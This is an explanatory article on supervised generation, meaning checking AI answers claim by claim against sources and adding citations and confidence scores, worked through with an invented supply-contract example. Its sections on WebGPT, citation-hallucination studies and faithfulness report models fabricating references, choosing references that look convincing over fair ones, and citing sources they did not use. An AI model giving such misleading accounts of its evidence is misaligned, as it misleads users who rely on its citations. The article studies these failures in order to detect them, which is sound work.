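# Supervised generation: checking enterprise AI answers against sources and marking them with citations and confidence

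## What supervised generation is

Supervised generation is a way of checking what a language model writes before anyone relies on it. A second system compares each statement in the model's answer with source documents. It adds a citation and a confidence score to the statements that the sources support, and flags the rest. Ceramic, an American search company, introduced the name for a product in March 2026. Supervised generation is unrelated to supervised learning, which is the training of a model on labelled examples. Most of its parts are older than the name and come from research on how to make a model show its evidence.

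Take an invented case. A company has a supply arrangement and keeps two documents on it. Source A, a contract from 2023, sets 90 days' notice and an exit charge of 12% of remaining fees, waived after three missed deliveries in a row. Source B, an amendment from 2025, cuts the notice to 60 days and contains nothing about the charge. A manager asks the company's AI assistant what it would take to leave early, and the assistant answers:

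> Notice is 90 days [A]. Leaving early costs 12% of remaining fees [A][B]. The charge is waived after two missed deliveries [B].

Only the sentence about the 12% is safe to act on, even though the answer looks careful, with four citations in three sentences. A supervised generation system would split the answer into statements and fetch the text relevant to each, either by following the assistant's citations or by searching again. A separate model would compare each statement with that text and return a verdict and a number, and the system would add the results to the answer.

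If the system works as intended, the manager sees the exit charge with a score and a link to A, and sees the waiver flagged because A requires three missed deliveries and B does not mention any. The error in the notice period is harder to catch. If the search finds only A, the statement matches its source and passes, even though the notice period has been 60 days since 2025. To catch the error, the system must also find B and treat an amendment as overriding the original contract.

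### Ceramic's product

Ceramic (2026) announced Supervised Generation on 16 March at GTC, a conference run by the chipmaker NVIDIA. The company described a layer that works alongside whatever language model a customer already has, which still writes the answers. Ceramic's search engine supplies evidence from the web, and a separate model checks the claims against that evidence before the answer reaches the user. The system gives each claim supported by the evidence a confidence score and a traceable citation, and flags in the text any claim it cannot verify. Customers can choose the checking model. Ceramic featured Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from NVIDIA.

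That choice was largely about cost. Ceramic (2026) explained in a post the next day that its search returns a large volume of text per query, so the checking model has to process long inputs. Long inputs normally take a lot of memory, because a model stores intermediate results for all the text it has processed. Nemotron 3 Nano reduces this storage by using a more efficient method in three of every four layers. Ceramic put the model's throughput at up to four times its predecessor's and its cost at $0.013 per million tokens (words or parts of words) with a 64,000-token context. It priced its search at $0.05 per 1,000 queries, with results in as little as 50 milliseconds.

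Neither text gives an accuracy figure. Ceramic did not report how often the checker passes claims that the evidence doesn't support or flags claims that it does. The company also did not explain how the system calculates its confidence score, so a buyer cannot tell whether the score is calibrated, meaning that claims scored 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. Ceramic calls its web evidence "verified" without explaining who verified it or how. It also presents the flag as a signal of what the model knows and does not know. That is too generous, because a flag shows only that the search and the checker together failed to back a claim, and the model may have been right but the search poor.

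That could easily happen with this search engine, which matches words, not meanings. In its guidance for developers, Ceramic warns that a query for "gym membership cost" may miss a page about "fitness center pricing". Similarly, a search for "exit charge" could miss a document that says "termination fee". Ceramic's *FAQs* recommend rewriting queries and trying several keyword variants, so a well-built checking layer could reduce the problem. In June 2026 Ceramic still listed English as the only language it supported.

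For a business, the larger gap is that the March announcement described only web evidence, and supply contracts are not on the web. In November 2026, Ceramic did offer on its homepage, *The Web Search API Built for LLMs*, to index a customer's private documents, but it offered this as part of its search service and did not connect it to checking claims.

The product probably never reached general release. In March it was in private beta with a waitlist. Ceramic had posted no follow-up on its blog by June, and its August developer documentation covered only search. In September the founder, Anna Patterson, a former Google vice-president, set out the company's direction in *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Search Infrastructure* (Patterson, 2026), which discusses pricing, rate limits and indexing for agents but does not mention Supervised Generation. The November homepage lists checking claims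 against live web sources as one use of the search service, but the product's name no longer appears there.

Ceramic probably now sells the search and leaves the checker to its customers. Exa's *Hallucination Detector*, a demo from another search company, uses much the same steps of splitting, searching and scoring. Ceramic's price had risen to $0.25 per 1,000 queries, but one search for each of the assistant's three statements would still cost less than a tenth of a cent, so the price of searching is unlikely to determine whether such checks are worth having.

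### Claims, sources and checkers

The assistant in the example probably uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a system searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to a model, which uses them to write the answer. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020), which combined what a model learned in training with an external store it can search. Lewis and Perez listed provenance, a record of where an answer came from, among the field's open problems.

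RAG alone does not solve it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers on text generation with evidence, points out that a standard RAG system gives no references unless its developers add a mechanism for them. Of the approaches that used outside evidence, 58% retrieved it before writing and 18% looked for it after writing. Ceramic's design is closer to the latter, but a company can also check a RAG assistant's output this way.

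The system checks each claim in an answer, meaning a statement that a reader could check on its own. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) defines a claim more strictly, as a single factual assertion that evidence could support or contradict and that makes sense without the rest of the answer. "The charge is waived after two missed deliveries" does not meet the last condition, because a reader who sees only that sentence cannot tell which charge or contract it concerns. The system has to rewrite it, perhaps as "The exit charge in the 2023 supply contract is waived after two missed deliveries", before it can usefully compare the claim with a source.

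The source is the document or passage that a claim is compared with, and the checker is the program or model that decides whether the source supports the claim. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) includes an example of a checker's instructions. Three small open models received a scientific claim and five sentences of evidence. They were to use only that evidence, pay close attention to numbers, units and qualifiers, and answer "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence".

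The last two verdicts should be kept separate. The waiver claim lacks evidence when checked against B but is wrong when checked against A, since the contract requires three missed deliveries. Ceramic described only one kind of flag, for claims that the system cannot verify, so a manager who saw it would not know whether the claim lacked evidence or was wrong.

### Cited, supported and true

A claim in an answer can be cited, supported or true, and these are separate properties. It is cited if the answer attaches a source to it, whether or not the source backs it. It is supported if the source, read by itself, establishes the whole claim, even if the claim is false. It is true if it matches the facts, which in the example are the terms that bind the company today.

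| Claim | Cited to | Supported? | True today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice is 90 days | A | Yes | No, it is 60 days |
| Leaving early costs 12% of remaining fees | A and B | Yes, by A; B adds nothing | Yes |
| The charge is waived after two missed deliveries | B | No | No, A requires three in a row |

The useless citation to B does some harm even though the claim is right. It suggests that two documents agree on the charge, and it sends a careful reader to an amendment that does not contain it. If the assistant had cited B alone, the claim would have been true and cited but unsupported. (Citation recall and citation precision, the usual measures of citation quality, count unsupported claims and useless citations separately.)

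*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021) gives the most exact definition of support, which it calls "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS. Let *s* be a sentence that makes sense by itself once one knows when it was said, and let *P* be the passage offered as its source. Then *s* is attributable to *P* if a typical hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

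A sentence that depends on its context has to be rewritten to stand alone before it is tested. In the group's example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies that he was 25. The sentence to test is then "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage that gives his date of birth in February 1943 and the album's release date in November 1968 supports this sentence without stating his age, because simple arithmetic is allowed.

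Rashkin and colleagues had annotators apply the test in two steps. The annotators first saw the output without its source and judged whether they could understand it, because people who can see the source tend to fill in what the output leaves out. Then they saw the source and judged whether all of the information in the output followed from it. The output failed if even a slight detail differed, so "two missed deliveries" would fail against A.

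The group deliberately left the truth of the sentence and the quality of the source to other measures. A hearer in 2026 would still affirm that, according to the 2023 contract, notice is 90 days. The outdated claim therefore passes the test, as it should, because the test checks only what A establishes.

### Early systems

Judging whether a passage supports a claim is more practical than judging whether the claim is true, which can take expertise and a lot of research. Judging support is a narrower task with a clearer procedure, and raters agree on it more often. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model searched, followed links and quoted extracts as references, then wrote its answer from the question and those references. The references were mainly meant to help the people who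 rated answers during training. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, raters preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators using the same browser 56% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their training rewarded references that raters would find convincing, whether or not these gave a fair picture of the evidence. The model sometimes quoted unreliable sites, and in one case it asserted that a person can make a wish come true by the power of thought. They warned that citations make answers look more authoritative and could lead people to rely too much on those answers.

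GopherCite, a DeepMind system that came a few months later, made the evidence easier to check. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had a 280-billion-parameter model answer each question with a quotation from a web page. Software restricted the model's output so that the quotation had to match the page word for word, which guarantees that the quotation exists. To judge whether it supports the answer, the group collected human ratings and trained a second, much smaller model on them.

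This second model is probably the closest precursor to the checker in supervised generation. It scored candidate answers together with their quotations, and the system showed the user the best one. On a set of 115 factual questions, raters found the writing model's first attempt both plausible and supported 50% of the time. When the scoring model picked from 64 attempts, the figure rose to 80%, close to the 84% for answers and evidence chosen by people. Menick and colleagues raised it to about 90% by having the system reply "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest scores. The samples are small, with margins of six to eight points on the 50% and 80% figures, but the gain from adding the second model is much larger than that.

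The same group then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Raters judged 59% of the answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted an article on the company's slogan. Such answers passed even though the instructions told raters not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false, a stricter rule than the AIS test uses.

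Menick and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to the format, which requires answers to be supported by quotes. Few people write pages explaining that a soft drink does not make wings grow, so a truthful answer has nothing to quote. Claims about what is absent are also hard to support this way. Supporting "No US President was ever an AI researcher" would require quoting the occupations of every president. Similarly, the exit charge in the supply contract is still 12% partly because the 2025 amendment does not change it, but no sentence in B can be quoted to show that. A person or program has to check the whole amendment to confirm that it leaves the charge alone.

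## How citations are attached to an answer

A system can attach citations to an answer in four ways. They differ in whether the system has access to the source and when it chooses the passage to cite.

| Method | Input | Steps | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing from memory | The question alone | The model writes the answer and its references together | An answer with references | The reference does not exist |
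| Citing while writing | The question and retrieved passages | The model adds a marker after each statement as it writes | An answer with markers that point to passages | The marker points to a passage that does not support the statement |
| Citing afterwards | A finished answer and a document collection | A program splits the answer, searches for each statement and attaches the best match | The same answer with links added | The match shares the statement's words but does not support it |
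| Quoting first | The question and retrieved documents | A model copies out relevant passages, software checks the copies, and a model writes from them | An answer built from checked quotations | The quotation is exact but irrelevant, or the answer departs from it |

The assistant in the supply-contract example cited while writing. Its superfluous [B] after the exit charge is a common slip with that method.

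### Citing from memory

A language model can produce references without access to any documents because its training text contained many references. According to *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of references in academic writing, the rigid format of citations makes them easy to imitate. A model combines author names, venues and technical terms that are likely in a given field, and the resulting reference looks right whether or not the work exists.

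Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, measured how often the works exist. They gave four models 144 questions from six groups of academic fields and asked for a paragraph with five or eight references, under five sets of instructions. This produced 17,443 references. A program looked up each one in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, two databases of scholarly work, and scored the records it found:

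> score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each term runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely that field matches. The program counted a reference as existing if the score was at least 0.85 and as fabricated if it was below 0.60. Anything in between was "unresolved".

The program could confirm at most 47.5% of a model's references, a share Claude Sonnet reached when asked for a survey of related work. Under the plainest instructions, Claude Sonnet reached 38.1% and GPT-4o 23.5%, while two small open models stayed below 10%. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because some references the program couldn't confirm are real. The group checked 35 of these by hand and found 16 fabricated, 4 real and 15 still uncertain. If those proportions hold throughout, the best result rises only to about 52%.

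The share of references that could be confirmed fell most when the instructions limited references to a span of recent years. For GPT-4o, it fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. Almost all of its references still had dates within that span, so a check of the format alone would have passed them.

Results vary widely between models. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models and could not confirm 11.4% of the references from GPT-5-mini, compared with 56.8% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor. These rates slightly overstate fabrication, since a web search found that 8 of 75 references counted as fabricated were real. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites *GhostCite*'s test of 13 models, in which fabrication rates ranged from 14% to 95%. The figures are hard to compare because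 studies prompt the models and define fabrication differently, as *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) points out. The best models of late 2026 may also do better, since they are well ahead of those that Zhao and colleagues and Naser tested.

Invented references are hard to spot by eye. Zhao and colleagues found some that paired real journals with titles they never published, and others that combined real surnames from a field into new author teams. A link doesn't show that a reference is real either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* summarises a 2023 study of ChatGPT in which 18% of the fabricated references came with a link, compared with 5% of the real ones.

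Citing from memory is nearly useless for a company's internal documents. If a model never saw a supply contract in training, any clause number it cites from memory is a guess.

### Citing while writing

If the system first retrieves passages and numbers them, the model can cite them by number. Software can then reject any number not on the list, which catches invented sources but not markers that point to the wrong passage.

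Anthropic's Citations API, a service for developers who build on its Claude models, follows this method and makes the pointers more exact. According to Anthropic (2025), the developer supplies PDF or plain-text documents, and the service splits them into sentences unless the developer chooses to divide them differently. The model receives the sentences with the question and cites specific sentences for the claims it draws from them.

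Anthropic's Citations API returns an answer in blocks, each with its own list of citations. In *Anthropic's new Citations API*, Willison (2025) describes trying it on one of his own articles when the service launched in January 2025. One block contained the claim that 18 organisations had models ranked above the original GPT-4. Its citation included the quoted sentences from the article, the document's number and title, and the quotation's position, from character 288 to 531. A program can use those positions to highlight the text in the original, so a reader doesn't have to search a long document for it.

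Anthropic reported that, in an internal test, the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most systems that developers had built themselves. Anthropic did not define the measure in its announcement. Endex, a customer that makes software for financial firms, said that problems with invented sources and formatting had fallen from 10% to 0%. Both companies have an interest in the product, and neither figure measures how often the cited sources support the claims in an answer.

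Willison considers such quotations fairly strong protection against invented details, because the user can confirm that the text came from the document. But someone has to read the quotation. If the assistant had cited the exact sentence in A about missed deliveries, the manager could have easily compared its "three" with the assistant's "two", but the citation would not have corrected the claim.

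### Citing afterwards

A system can also add citations after the answer is written. It searches a collection for each statement and attaches the best passage it finds. This works on text from any model, including text written without retrieval, and Ceramic's product worked in much this way. However, a search nearly always returns something, even when no passage supports the statement. A search for "the charge is waived after two missed deliveries" may well return the clause on three missed deliveries, since the two share almost every word.

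Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this method with citing while writing on four sets of test data. Coverage, in their study, is the share of the expected citations that appear in the response. Correctness also takes account of how many of the citations given were wrong. The fairest comparison is between the two versions that added a standard search step:

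| Test data | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (ALCE) | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| Questions on long documents (LongBench-Cite) | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| Scientific writing (REASONS) | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| Short factual claims (FEVER) | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

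Adding citations after writing covered more of the expected sources than citing while writing on all four sets, though the gain was tiny for scientific writing. Its citations were less correct on three of the sets. More elaborate versions of both methods also had mixed results. On the short factual claims, a version that reasoned step by step while writing reached 94% correctness but only 27% coverage. On the general questions, a version that searched and checked repeatedly after writing did about twice as well on both measures as its counterpart that cited while writing.

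Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the answer is written for high-stakes work, and citing while writing where precision matters most. Their strongest argument comes from a human evaluation, where every claim was properly supported in 78% of the responses cited afterwards and 69% of those cited while writing. But these averages mix several systems, including versions without a search step. The printed prompts for those versions are not equivalent, because only the one for citing while writing supplies context. Nearly all the runs used a single small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

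Retrieval had a clearer effect. On the short factual claims, adding a search step raised correctness from 27% to 77% when the model cited while writing, a much larger change than any from changing when the citations were added. A company that has to choose between the two should probably improve its search first.

### From documents to passages

If a citation only links to a 60-page contract, the reader still has to find the passage that supports the claim. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tests FullCite, a research system that addresses this by requiring the document's identifier and a word-for-word quotation after each claim.

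The group tried three ways to get citations from the model. The simplest was to ask for them in the prompt. The second restricted the model's output as it wrote, so that it could only follow the required format and use quotations that matched a document. The third let the model write freely, then replaced any inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the document the model had named.

The two small open models tested were usually better at finding the right document than the right passage. On biomedical questions, with prompting alone, Qwen3-8B scored 58 out of 100 for documents and 6 for passages. Scores rise when a model finds the expected items and fall when it includes wrong ones. Repairing the quotations afterwards raised the passage score to 24 but lowered the document score to 49. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the same repair raised the passage score from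 13 to 62.

However, FullCite is not clearly better than simpler systems. A baseline that wrote the answer first, then searched the documents for each sentence, scored 94 for documents and 75 for passages on ASQA, ahead of every version of FullCite. It also led on questions written by experts in 32 fields, but not on the biomedical ones. With strict formats, about 40% of attempts on ASQA still failed after the permitted retries, and the system declined to answer.

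The order of the documents also affected the citations. Each biomedical question came with five documents, but 81.8% of the citations went to the first two. If a company's search lists the 2023 contract above the 2025 amendment, the assistant may cite the contract partly because it is listed higher.

Even the correct sentence may contain too much or too little text for a citation. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site. The sentence with the answer begins "Designated a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 1981", but goes on to discuss climate change and pollution and never names the reef. The paper's method cites only that opening clause and the earlier clause that names the reef.

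The group marked up 800 examples by hand, half of which needed more than one piece of text, and used them with machine-generated examples to train small models. Training raised one model's word overlap with the human markings from 0.46 to 0.73, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another reached 0.65, compared with 0.53 for a model of the same size trained to cite whole sentences. Word overlap is only a rough measure of whether a citation supports the answer, since a citation can match the human marking almost perfectly and still leave out a crucial word.

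A citation to a contract needs to include any other text required to understand the cited passage. For example, an amendment might read "the period in clause 9 is replaced by 60 days". This supports a claim about the notice period only if the citation also includes the heading of clause 9, which shows that the clause is about notice.

### Quoting first: EvidenT

If finding the right passage is the hard part, a system can do that before it writes anything. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Bloomberg, the financial data company. The system grew out of a month-long pilot of an ordinary RAG assistant, in which 55 employees in roles such as operations, legal and support asked about 4,000 questions.

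The pilot exposed three faults in the citations. Some links looked plausible but did not match any document the search had retrieved. Others led to a real document that did not contain the cited content, a fault the group calls citation drift. Others led to the right document, but the user had to search a long, untidy text for the relevant lines.

EvidenT starts by sending the question to the company's separate wikis, manuals and documentation sites, each with its own search. A language model then copies out relevant passages word for word, and records each one with the address of its document. Before any of this reaches the answer, software checks the copies by counting sequences of five consecutive words. For a passage *p* and a document *d*:

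> overlap(*p*, *d*) = five-word sequences in *p* that also occur in *d* ÷ all five-word sequences in *p*

The result determines what happens to the passage:

- Above 0.7, the software keeps the passage and its link.
- Above 0 but no higher than 0.7, it cuts the passage down to the part that matches.
- At 0, it suspects citation drift and compares the passage with the other retrieved documents. If one of them scores above 0.7, it corrects the link.
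- If no document matches, it drops the passage.

In a second call, the model writes the answer from the remaining passages alone, with a link after each sentence. Clicking a link takes the user to the highlighted text in the source.

In the supply contract example, suppose A reads "The supplier shall waive the exit charge after three missed deliveries in a row", and the model copies "two" for "three". The copy has 14 words and therefore ten five-word sequences, five of which contain the error. The overlap is 0.5, so the software trims the passage and removes the wrong number. The software can miss the same error in a longer passage. A 21-word passage has 17 sequences, and a wrong word in the middle affects only five of them. The overlap is then 12/17, or about 0.71, so the software keeps the whole passage, including the error.

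A stricter threshold would catch more such errors but lose more evidence. In Bloomberg's tests, a threshold of 0.7 kept 91% of the passages and 0.9 kept 81%. The group reports that the share of partly unsupported passages fell from 10.7% to 0.6% at the chosen setting. But that measurement uses the same overlap as the filter, so the altered 21-word passage would count as fully supported.

Kabra and colleagues chose word matching over entailment models, which predict whether one text follows from another, partly for speed and partly because Bloomberg's technical documents are very different from the text those models were trained on. EvidenT took about 12 seconds per question, compared with about 10 for the ordinary assistant.

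They tested the system on about 500 questions from the pilot, using a smaller and a larger version of Meta's open Llama model. One comparison system simply asked the model for citations ("direct prompting"), and another demanded one after every sentence:

| Method | Answers with an invalid link, smaller / larger model | "Groundedness", smaller / larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 31% / 18% | 52% / 73% |
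| A citation after every sentence | 54% / 23% | 47% / 71% |
| EvidenT | 0% / 0% | 77% / 93% |

The fall to zero is convincing, because the software can compare every link with the list of retrieved documents. Demanding more citations produced more invalid links, especially from the smaller model. A company that asks its assistant for a source after every sentence, hoping to make it more careful, could therefore get more invalid links.

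"Groundedness" is a much weaker result than it sounds. For each question, experts listed one or more documents sufficient to answer it, and an answer passed if it cited at least one of them. The supply-contract answer would pass if the experts had listed A, even though its waiver is wrong and its notice period is outdated. The 93% therefore shows that the larger model nearly always cited a useful document, but it does not show how many of the model's claims had support.

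The overlap check also covers only the copied passages, not the final answer, so the second call could still combine two accurate quotations into a false statement. Bloomberg found that about 98% of ten-word sequences from EvidenT matched the cited documents, compared with about 30% from direct prompting. But the EvidenT figure includes the copied passages as well as the answers, so it does not measure the final wording alone. A passage can also be copied exactly without being useful. Two annotators who reviewed 50 questions judged 87% of the larger model's passages at least partly relevant, and 58% of the smaller model's.

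Bloomberg then ran the system for five months with more than 200 employees. Its helpfulness ratings were 28% higher, in relative terms, than the ordinary assistant's, and 90% of users kept using it. Kabra and colleagues caution that the quality of the search, the interface and the mix of users also affect these figures. They intend EvidenT for answers that stay close to the source, not for synthesis or heavy paraphrase. It would be a poor fit for a question like whether the exit charge still applies after the amendment, because the answer depends partly on what B leaves out.

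### Whether the model used the source

A citation can be correct even if the model never used the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training and then search for a document to cite. If that document names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful, whereas a document about Berlin's nightlife would make it incorrect as well.

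Citations added after writing cannot be faithful in this sense, because the text is written before the source is found. To find out whether citing while writing does better, the group tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents. They took short phrases that the model had cited, typically two to four words long, inserted them in other documents, and asked the same questions again. A bare phrase such as "Emperor penguin" supports no claim, so a model that cites it is probably just matching words.

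When the phrase was planted in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. It did so in 57% of cases for documents it had judged relevant but not cited, and in 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The 57% is better read as the highest of three results from artificial conditions, since ordinary documents do not contain planted phrases, although the paper's abstract presents it as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. It still shows that a few matching words in a relevant document can be enough for the model to cite it.

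In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside the model Llama-3.1-8B for what causes it to add a citation. They ran each question once with a document that answers it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant document of similar structure. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. After each change, they measured whether the model was more likely to open a citation or to end the sentence.

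Whether the model cited a source depended heavily on matching names. The question was the same in both runs, but swapping the model's internal values for "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved by a factor of 1.2, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and the accuracy of its answers barely changed.

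This suggests that citing and answering are at least partly separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model arrived at its answer, so it may still have used the document. They also studied only one small model, mostly with one document at a time.

A manager who only needs to know whether the contract sets a 12% charge doesn't need to know whether the model read the figure in source A or guessed it. If the charge is in source A, the source supports the claim, and a checker that compares the two returns the same result in either case.

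The origin matters when someone uses the citation to understand how the system works. An auditor may want to know why the assistant gave a certain answer, and a list of sources found afterwards cannot explain that. The origin also matters when documents change, for example when the company replaces contract A with a version that sets the charge at 15%. An assistant that draws on the document should change its answer, but one that answers from memory may repeat the old figure and cite the new contract for it. The company can test this by altering the figure in a copy and asking again. Wallat and colleagues propose much the same test, in which the model should change its statement or find another basis for it if the relevant information in a cited document changes.

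## How each claim is checked against its source

An answer with genuine, exact citations can still contain claims that its sources do not support, so a supervised generation system has to test each claim. It may then combine the verdicts into a score for the whole answer.

### Splitting the answer

A program can split an answer into sentences using punctuation alone, but splitting it into smaller claims usually requires a language model. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research method that works through an answer one sentence at a time. A model first determines whether the sentence contains anything that evidence could confirm or refute. If it doesn't, the sentence is dropped. If it mixes fact with opinion, the model removes the opinion.

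The model then looks for words with more than one possible meaning. In "They will update the policy next year", it has to work out from the question and the nearby sentences who "they" are and which policy and year the sentence refers to. If readers would probably disagree about the meaning, Claimify sets aside the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Otherwise it splits the sentence into claims that make sense alone and puts square brackets around anything it inferred. In the waiver claim from the supply-contract example, the brackets would enclose "exit" and "in the 2023 supply contract".

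Claimify agreed with human annotators about 92% of the time on whether a sentence in a Microsoft Copilot answer contained a factual claim. Of two older methods, DnD extracted claims from 97% of the sentences that had none, while VeriScore missed about a third of the sentences that had one. VeriScore's mistake is more dangerous because no later step can catch a false statement that was never extracted. A system should therefore mark the sentences it skipped, or a manager may assume that they passed.

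Splitting an answer into claims seldom distorts it. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a hand check of 410 claims found one that misstated the answer and 13 that still needed the surrounding text. But a model could correct a mistake as it rewrites the answer, for example by changing "two missed deliveries" to "three", and the checker would then pass a claim that the assistant never made. HallDetect, a system described in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), guards against this by having the model copy the answer's wording exactly, though a copied claim may then refer to "the charge" without specifying which one.

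Leaving out context can reverse a verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith defends government regulation. If the claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might find him opposing regulation of AI, and the checker would reject a claim that was right about the podcast. To measure how often this happens, they wrote a second version of each claim with all the available context, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. With Claimify's claims and Google searches, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of claims. For another 7.9%, both versions passed, but the evidence found for the shorter one did not support the fuller one.

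In the supply-contract example, the added context determines whether the system can catch the outdated notice period. If the model turns "Notice is 90 days" into "Notice in the 2023 contract is 90 days", the claim is true and the amendment does not contradict it. If the model writes "The company must now give 90 days' notice", the amendment contradicts the claim. The second version is closer to what the assistant meant, because the manager asked what it would take to leave.

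### Half-true sentences

Suppose the assistant had put two of its statements into one sentence: "Notice is 90 days, and the exit charge is waived after two missed deliveries." A checker that compares the whole sentence with A rejects all of it, because A requires three missed deliveries in a row. If the system splits the sentence first, the notice period passes with a citation to A, and the manager sees a flag only on the waiver.

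Splitting a claim into separate facts makes errors easier to locate but does not reliably make the verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small checkers, compared eight checkers on whole claims and on the separate facts within them, typically two to four per claim. Splitting raised GPT-4's average accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4, and multiplied time and cost by two to four. The best size for a claim also depends on the checker, according to research summarised in *CREDENCE* (2026).

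Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, looked for the conditions under which splitting helps. They split 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts. Annotators marked the evidence for each part and labelled it true, false or unverified. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model then judged whether each rumour was true, with these scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

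| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all the evidence | 0.56 |
| The parts, each with all the evidence and its correct label | 0.59 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence and its correct label | 0.63 |
| The parts, each with its own evidence but no label | 0.55 |

The gain to 0.59 could be due to chance. The 0.63 is more convincing, but it relied on correct labels, which a working system does not have in advance. When the group used the model's own predictions instead, the score was 0.60 if each part was given its own evidence and 0.43 if each part was given all the evidence. So splitting helps little, and may do harm, unless the system can match each part with the right passage.

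### Finding the evidence

A system can check an answer against the passages the assistant used, or it can run a new search. A Stanford lecture recommends the first method for RAG answers and the second for other answers. Reusing the passages is quick and shows whether the assistant kept to its evidence, but the check will miss anything the original search missed, such as an amendment.

A new search could find the amendment, but the Stanford lecture warns of confirmation bias. A query based on the claim tends to find text that resembles the claim. The query "Notice is 90 days" matches the old contract better than the amendment, which contains "60 days". A query that leaves out the number, such as "current notice period for the supply contract", is more likely to find the amendment.

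Metropolitansky and Larson used two search procedures from earlier work. In one, a model searches Google five times, refining its query as it reads the results, and keeps the top three results from each search. The other makes a single Bing search and keeps three results. When a search found nothing, they counted the claim as unsupported. A company that adopts this rule should record failed searches separately, since a poor query can miss evidence that supports the claim.

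A search can also return a source that matches the claim's wording but is about something else. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example of a sentence that calls Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If a splitter reduces it to "Miller has been described as an architect", the search may find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the claim would pass with a citation to the wrong person.

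The system also has to choose how much evidence to give the checker at once. With all the text in one input, the checker may overlook a small contradiction, as *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) points out, but with one passage at a time it may miss evidence elsewhere. MiniCheck compares the claim with each document separately and keeps the best result:

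> verdict(*c*) = the highest value of *M*(*D*, *c*) over all documents *D*

Here *M*(*D*, *c*) is 1 if document *D* supports claim *c* and 0 if it does not, so one supporting document is enough.

That rule works badly for amended contracts. The original contract, A, supports a notice period of 90 days, so that claim passes whatever the amendment, B, contains. Suppose B reads "the period in clause 9 is replaced by 60 days" and the assistant correctly answers 60 days. Neither document supports that answer alone, because A gives a different number and B does not mention that clause 9 is about notice. The checker would accept the outdated answer and reject the current one. MiniCheck's developers note that a user can join several documents into one input, which would give the checker enough information to accept the 60 days, but it would still have to work out that the amendment overrides the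 contract.

### Reaching a verdict

A checker can judge a claim as supported, contradicted or not enough information, although many checkers merge the last two. Checkers decide by matching text, using a small model trained for the task, or giving a large general model a set of rules.

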